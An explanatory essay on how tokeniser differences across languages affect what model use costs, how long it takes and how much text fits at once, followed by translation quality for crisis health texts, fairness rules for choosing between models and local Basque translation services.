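A model can also perform equally well in two languages even if one takes more tokens. In *Language Equality has a Price*, Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026) had nine language models play 14 dialogue games, such as describing a word without using certain related words, in the 24 official languages of the European Union and six others. Scores run from 0 to 100 and combine how often a model followed the rules with how well it played. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 92.0 in Maltese and 91.8 in English, although Maltese took about 3.0 tokens per word and English about 1.4. The games don't involve translation,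 but they require the model to read and write the language.

A flat price per page would make translation cost the same for every language. But pages with more tokens would still take longer to process, and their translations could still be worse.

A translation system can be usable in two languages without being equally good in both, as when readers can rely on both a good Swahili translation and an excellent Spanish one. Equal quality doesn't guarantee usability either, because translations into both languages could be equally incomprehensible.

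### How token counts become money, delay and lost context

Companies that sell access to language models usually charge by the token, with one price for the text a model reads and a higher one for the text it writes:

$$\text{cost} = p_{\text{in}} N_{\text{in}} + p_{\text{out}} N_{\text{out}}$$

Here $N_{\text{in}}$ and $N_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of tokens read and written, and $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the prices per token. Suppose the prices are 2 dollars per million tokens read and 10 dollars per million written, and a health service has leaflets that take a million tokens in English. The table compares the bill for a language with a token parity of 1 and one with a parity of 2:

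| Task | Bill at a parity of 1 (dollars) | Bill at a parity of 2 (dollars) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating from English into the language | 2 + 10 = 12 | 2 + 20 = 22 | 83% |
| Translating from the language into English | 2 + 10 = 12 | 4 + 10 = 14 | 17% |
| Rewriting the leaflets within the language | 2 + 10 = 12 | 4 + 20 = 24 | 100% |

A parity of 2 therefore doubles the bill only when the whole task is in that language. In translation, most of the extra cost comes from generating text in that language.

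Delay follows a similar pattern, because a model writes one token after another. At 100 tokens per second, a leaflet of 1,000 tokens takes 10 seconds to write and one of 2,000 tokens takes 20. Reading is less of a problem, since a model can process a text's tokens in parallel. Petrov and colleagues timed RoBERTa, an older model that reads text but doesn't generate it. Shan text, from a language of Myanmar, needed almost 19 times as many tokens as English but took less than twice as long to process.

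The context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can handle at once, also holds less content. Dividing its size by the token parity gives the equivalent amount of English. At a parity of 2, a window of 128,000 tokens holds as much content as 64,000 tokens of English. Roy, Roy and Patel (2026), in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, made this calculation for 120 short Python lessons, using OpenAI's GPT-4o tokeniser. The window held the equivalent of about 82,000 English tokens in Bengali and 54,000 in Yoruba.

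For short requests, the extra cost is tiny. At 2.50 dollars per million tokens read, Roy and colleagues put it at 7 cents per thousand requests in Bengali and 18 cents in Yoruba. It can be much larger in long conversations, because many programs resend the whole history with each new message. Serval simulated such a conversation in French at a parity of 1.41, adding the equivalent of 5,000 English tokens per turn. He used the prices of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which double once a request exceeds 200,000 tokens. French crossed that limit at turn 29 and English at turn 41. Between those turns, each French turn cost 2.8 times as much as the English one, and the total French bill was at one point more than double the English.

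### What speakers of different languages pay

Two studies from 2023 were the first to measure these differences systematically. Petrov and colleagues compared token counts for the same 2,000 sentences in 200 languages. Processing German or Italian with GPT-4 then cost about 50% more than English, and four languages, including Shan and Odia, cost more than 12 times as much. Existing tokenisers for French, German or Vietnamese also favoured English, probably because English words appear in text in nearly every language. A French tokeniser needed 1.2 times as many tokens for English as for French, but 1.6 times as many for Catalan, which is much closer to French.

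*Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (Ahia, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) measured the cost of running tasks in 22 languages. Summarising news articles with ChatGPT cost up to four times as much in Telugu and Amharic as in English. ChatGPT could then handle only 4,096 tokens at once, so most test articles in these two languages left no room for even one worked example in the prompt. In languages where examples did fit, they usually improved the results.

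Ahia and colleagues also found that costs tended to be higher for languages whose main country ranks lower on the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. The correlation was about −0.4 on all three tasks they examined. They call this a double unfairness, in which people in poorer countries pay more for worse results. The evidence that results are worse is weaker, because languages of higher-ranked countries tended to do better on fact-checking but mostly did worse on news summaries.

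Newer tokenisers have reduced the largest differences, but clear gaps remain even within Europe. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages* (Ovcharov, 2026) measured tokens per word on the same texts in 25 languages and averaged the results over six current tokenisers. English averaged 1.23 tokens per word, French 1.52, Polish 2.25, Finnish 2.99 and Maltese 3.10. Greek ranged from 2.29 with the tokeniser of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to 5.73 with Qwen3's, so a user's choice of model can affect the token count as much as the language does.

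Tokens per word don't convert directly into prices. Hakimov and colleagues instead calculated costs from the tokens their games used. Across all nine models, the median language other than English cost 31% more than English and scored 10% lower. For Irish, the median model cost 2.2 times as much as for English and achieved 58% of its English score.

A newer tokeniser can also be fairer without being cheaper. Serval found that the tokeniser of Anthropic's fifth-generation Claude models had a token parity of 1.45 for French, compared with about 1.57 for the older Claude Haiku 4.5. But the newer tokeniser produced 84,000 tokens for the English test text, while the other companies' tokenisers produced 52,000 to 54,000. For French it produced 122,000, compared with 71,000 for Mistral's. Hakimov and colleagues also found that Claude Opus 4.8 used about 50% more tokens per word than the median model.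 Prices per document are therefore more useful to customers than prices per token, because one company's tokens may hold much less text than another's.

### Charging by the character

Providers could charge by the character instead, as Google did for some services in 2023. The figures of Petrov and colleagues show what this would do to prices:

| Language | Price relative to English, per token (GPT-4) | Price relative to English, per character |
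|---|---|---|
| Shan | 15.05 | 1.42 |
| Burmese | 11.70 | 1.24 |
| Arabic | 3.04 | 0.88 |
| Bulgarian | 2.64 | 1.04 |
| Italian | 1.64 | 1.18 |
| Chinese | 1.91 | 0.34 |

Most of the gap with English would disappear, but Chinese would become very cheap because one Chinese character often stands for a whole word. Shan would still cost more than four times as much as Chinese. To remove the price gap completely, a provider would have to charge by content, for instance by dividing each bill by the language's token parity. The provider or its other customers would then have to pay for the extra computation.

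Neither method would change how the model works. Shan text would still take longer to process and fill the context window sooner, and translation quality would stay the same.

### How large the quality gap is on health and crisis texts

For many languages, poor quality is a more serious problem than price. *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (Bansal, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) tested Google Translate, Microsoft Translator and five language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 2,100 pandemic-related sentences in English and 36 other languages. A system counted as usable for a language if it scored at least 30 on BLEU and 45 on chrF++, and as borderline if it reached only one of those scores.

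The table shows how many languages had at least one usable system. The priority languages are those that aid organisations needed most during the COVID-19 pandemic.

| Group | Languages | Usable from English | Usable into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages that link many communities, such as Spanish and Swahili | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Other large Asian languages, such as Bengali and Malay | 8 | 3 | 8 |
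| Priority languages, such as Amharic and Dinka | 19 | 2 | About half |

Khmer and Lingala were the only two priority languages with usable translation from English, and both results are doubtful. Bansal and colleagues scored Khmer by characters, which they warn tends to inflate scores. For Lingala, only Microsoft's system scored well, 19 chrF++ points ahead of the next best, but the test sentences have been public since 2020, so its training data may have included them.

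Scores are easiest to compare for translation into English, where the best system scored 75.2 chrF++ from Latin American Spanish and 61.1 from Amharic. For translation from English, the best scores were 75.1 into Spanish and 35.8 into Amharic.

Availability has improved faster than quality. When aid organisations and technology companies created the test in 2020, more than half of its languages had no commercial translation system. By 2026, GPT-5.4-mini could produce translations in all 36. Quality can also fall without warning. Google's score for translating Somali into English dropped from 57.5 in 2023 to 37.1 in 2025, then recovered to 59.4 in 2026.

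The thresholds are rules of thumb, and Bansal and colleagues checked them with human judges for only a few languages, all translated into English. They also used small, cheap models from Google and Anthropic, so larger or newer ones may do better. But many priority languages were so far below the thresholds that modestly lower thresholds or modestly better models wouldn't make them usable.

Most of the errors affect the people who receive translated information. A doctor who reads English can often understand a message from an Amharic speaker, but the patient may not understand the translated reply and, without knowing English, can't check it against the original. Translation is also weakest where people need it most. According to figures cited by Bansal and colleagues, epidemics and other biological disasters made up 32% of natural disasters in Africa between 1995 and 2022, compared with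 11% worldwide. Of the African languages in the test, only Arabic, Swahili and Lingala had usable translation in both directions.

### The argument that developers owe languages token parity

Petrov and colleagues argue that developers should train future models with tokenisers that produce similar numbers of tokens for the same content in every language. Their case rests on five premises:

1. People should be able to use the same service on similar terms, whatever language they speak.
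2. A language that needs more tokens gets worse terms, in the form of higher bills, longer waits and less room for text.
3. Developers choose the tokeniser, and users can't change it.
4. Developers could make token counts much more equal at little cost to English.
5. Other remedies, such as a different way of charging, leave some of the disadvantages in place.

Longer texts do cost more to process, and a company might object to the demand for similar terms for that reason, but the texts are longer partly because of the tokeniser the company chose. In *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted*, Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues (2026) argue that developers too often reuse an old tokeniser without asking whether it suits the languages they want to serve. They want developers to treat the choice of tokeniser as a central design decision and to document their reasons for it.

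Balanced training text alone doesn't produce equal token counts across languages, as Ahia and colleagues also found. Petrov and colleagues propose training a tokeniser for each language and then combining them by adding one token at a time, each time for the language that needs the most tokens for the same content.

They support the claim that English would be little affected with a calculation on GPT-4's tokeniser, which has about 100,000 entries. With a third of the entries, English text would be 10% longer in tokens, and with a tenth it would be 30% longer. Most of the vocabulary could therefore go to other languages without making English text much longer. The calculation covers only the length of English text, so it doesn't show whether the model would work as well.

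Replacing the tokeniser of an existing model is expensive and can make its translations worse. Alqahtani and colleagues point out that many low-resource communities can't afford to retrain a model. The argument is therefore most convincing for large developers about to train a new model anyway.

### What token parity would leave undone

A developer can reach parity by tokenising English less efficiently. Serval trained tokenisers with 50,000 entries on French and English parliamentary debates and varied the share of French. Raising that share from 0% to 25% reduced the token parity of French from about 1.82 to 1.17. Raising it to 75% shortened French text by only another 2.3% and made English text 3.8% longer. At the highest share of French, parity fell to about 0.75, mainly because English was tokenised so inefficiently.

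Parity can also worsen when a tokeniser improves for both languages. Between the first and third versions of a tokeniser that Serval designed for French, French text became about 3% shorter in tokens and English text about 5% shorter, so parity rose from 1.18 to 1.20. By a strict standard of parity, the third version is worse. Developers should therefore report the number of tokens in each language as well as the ratio.

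A second objection is that equal token counts needn't bring equal quality, as the Southeast Asian comparison showed. *TokEval* (2026), a set of tools for evaluating tokenisers, includes a Gini coefficient for fairness between languages, but warns that such measures cover only how efficiently text is tokenised, not how well a model handles each language. This objection doesn't refute the argument for parity, which is based on price, speed and how much text a model can process at once. But that argument gives no reason to expect that parity would make Amharic translations usable.

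An average score can also hide poor performance in one language. In Hakimov and colleagues' games, Mistral Large 3 averaged 40.5 over 30 languages but scored 12.3 in Maltese. Developers who compare tokenisers by average score could easily choose one that works badly for a small language, so they also need a rule for weighing gains in one language against losses in another.

### The average, the worst-off and a guaranteed minimum

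Suppose a developer can afford to train only one of three models. The invented scores below run from 0 to 100, mean the same in every language, and make a translation usable at 45 or more:

| Model | Large language | Medium language | Small language | Average | Lowest score | Usable languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 62 | 20 | 54.0 | 20 | 2 |
| B | 70 | 46 | 45 | 53.7 | 45 | 3 |
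| C | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50.0 | 50 | 3 |

A developer who maximises the average would choose model A, although its translations are useless to speakers of the small language. Model B would make them usable while lowering the average by only 0.3 points. Weighting languages by their number of speakers makes the case for A much stronger. If 90% of speakers use the large language, 9% the medium one and 1% the small one, the average is 77.8 for A and 67.6 for B. Small languages such as Basque, which has about 750,000 speakers, would then barely affect the average.

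The rule of raising the worst-off language as far as possible leads to model C. Compared with B, the small language gains 5 points and the medium one 4, but the large one loses 20. The rule allows any loss to the better-served languages for a small gain to the worst-served one, as long as none of them falls below it.

A developer could instead guarantee a minimum score of 45 in every language and then maximise the average, which would mean choosing model B. For health information this seems the most reasonable of the three rules, because making an unusable translation usable matters more than improving one that people already understand. But the choice depends on the threshold, and if a translation had to score 50 to be safe, only model C would qualify.

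The rule must also cover cases where no model reaches the minimum in every language, as with the priority languages in the crisis test. A developer who only maximised the number of usable languages might concentrate on those just below the threshold and ignore Dinka, for which no system was even borderline in either translation direction. The rule could therefore also require progress for the languages furthest from the threshold. Developers would also need human ratings to set a threshold that means the same in every language.

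The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights already contains a guarantee of this kind. Anyone may write to the EU's institutions in one of the languages of its treaties and must receive an answer in the same language. The guarantee does not require that every language receive equal resources. It binds public institutions rather than companies, and Basque is not one of the 24 languages it covers.

### Separate services for one language or region

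Communities can build their own translation services rather than wait for global companies to serve them better. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez, 2026) describes several built for Basque speakers. The Basque Government provides Itzuli, and the research centre Vicomtech developed Batua. Both cover Basque, Spanish, French and English. Elia, from the Elhuyar Foundation, covers the same four languages plus Catalan and Galician. Researchers at the University of the Basque Country have released open translation models and adapted Meta's Llama 3.1 to Basque under the name Latxa.

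A service for four languages can give each one a far larger share of its vocabulary than a service for 200 can. Its developers can also choose training text and tests that suit local users, and a public body can keep it running even if it makes no profit. But it covers few languages, so a Basque speaker who needs to communicate in Arabic has to use a global service or translate through Spanish, and the extra step can introduce more mistakes.

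Local control doesn't automatically produce better translations. Murillo and colleagues tested how systems handle gender, which Basque grammar doesn't mark but Spanish and French do. They translated 1,827 Basque sentences that mention occupations and compared the share of masculine and feminine forms with employment figures from the Basque Country. All the systems used masculine forms too often. For example, women make up 96.5% of housekeepers there, but many translations used the masculine form for that job.

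The table shows how closely the Spanish translations followed the employment figures, where 1 would be a perfect correlation:

| System | Correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 |
| Latxa, 70 billion parameters | 0.41 |
| Google Translate | 0.39 |
| Batua | 0.32 |
| Itzuli | 0.28 |
| Elia | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 0.22 |

Adapting Llama to Basque nearly doubled its correlation, so local work can help. But all three local services scored below Google Translate and GPT-5. The test covers only one kind of error, so it doesn't show which system translates Basque best overall.

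The main objection to separate services is that most communities can't pay for them. The Basque Country has its own government and universities, and the Basque Government, Spain and the EU helped fund the research by Murillo and colleagues. Speakers of Dinka or Kanuri have no comparable support. Free open models only partly solve this because, as Ahia and colleagues point out, running them for many users still takes expensive hardware and technical skill. Their tokenisers can also be worse. In the programming lessons, Bengali needed 1.56 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4o, but about 4.5 times as many with the open models Qwen2.5 and Mistral-7B.

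Even wealthy regions can't rely on open models alone. Hakimov and colleagues tested two commercial models and seven open ones, and both commercial models scored higher than every open model in all 24 official EU languages. In Irish, GPT-5.4 scored 84.9 and the best open model 40.5. The open models' scores tended to rise with the amount of web text in a language (a correlation of 0.72), while the commercial models' scores hardly varied with it. They conclude that Europe must either depend on foreign companies or pay for resources that the open web lacks, such as text from public broadcasters' archives. They didn't test EU-funded models such as Salamandra, so it isn't clear how much public funding has already narrowed the gap.
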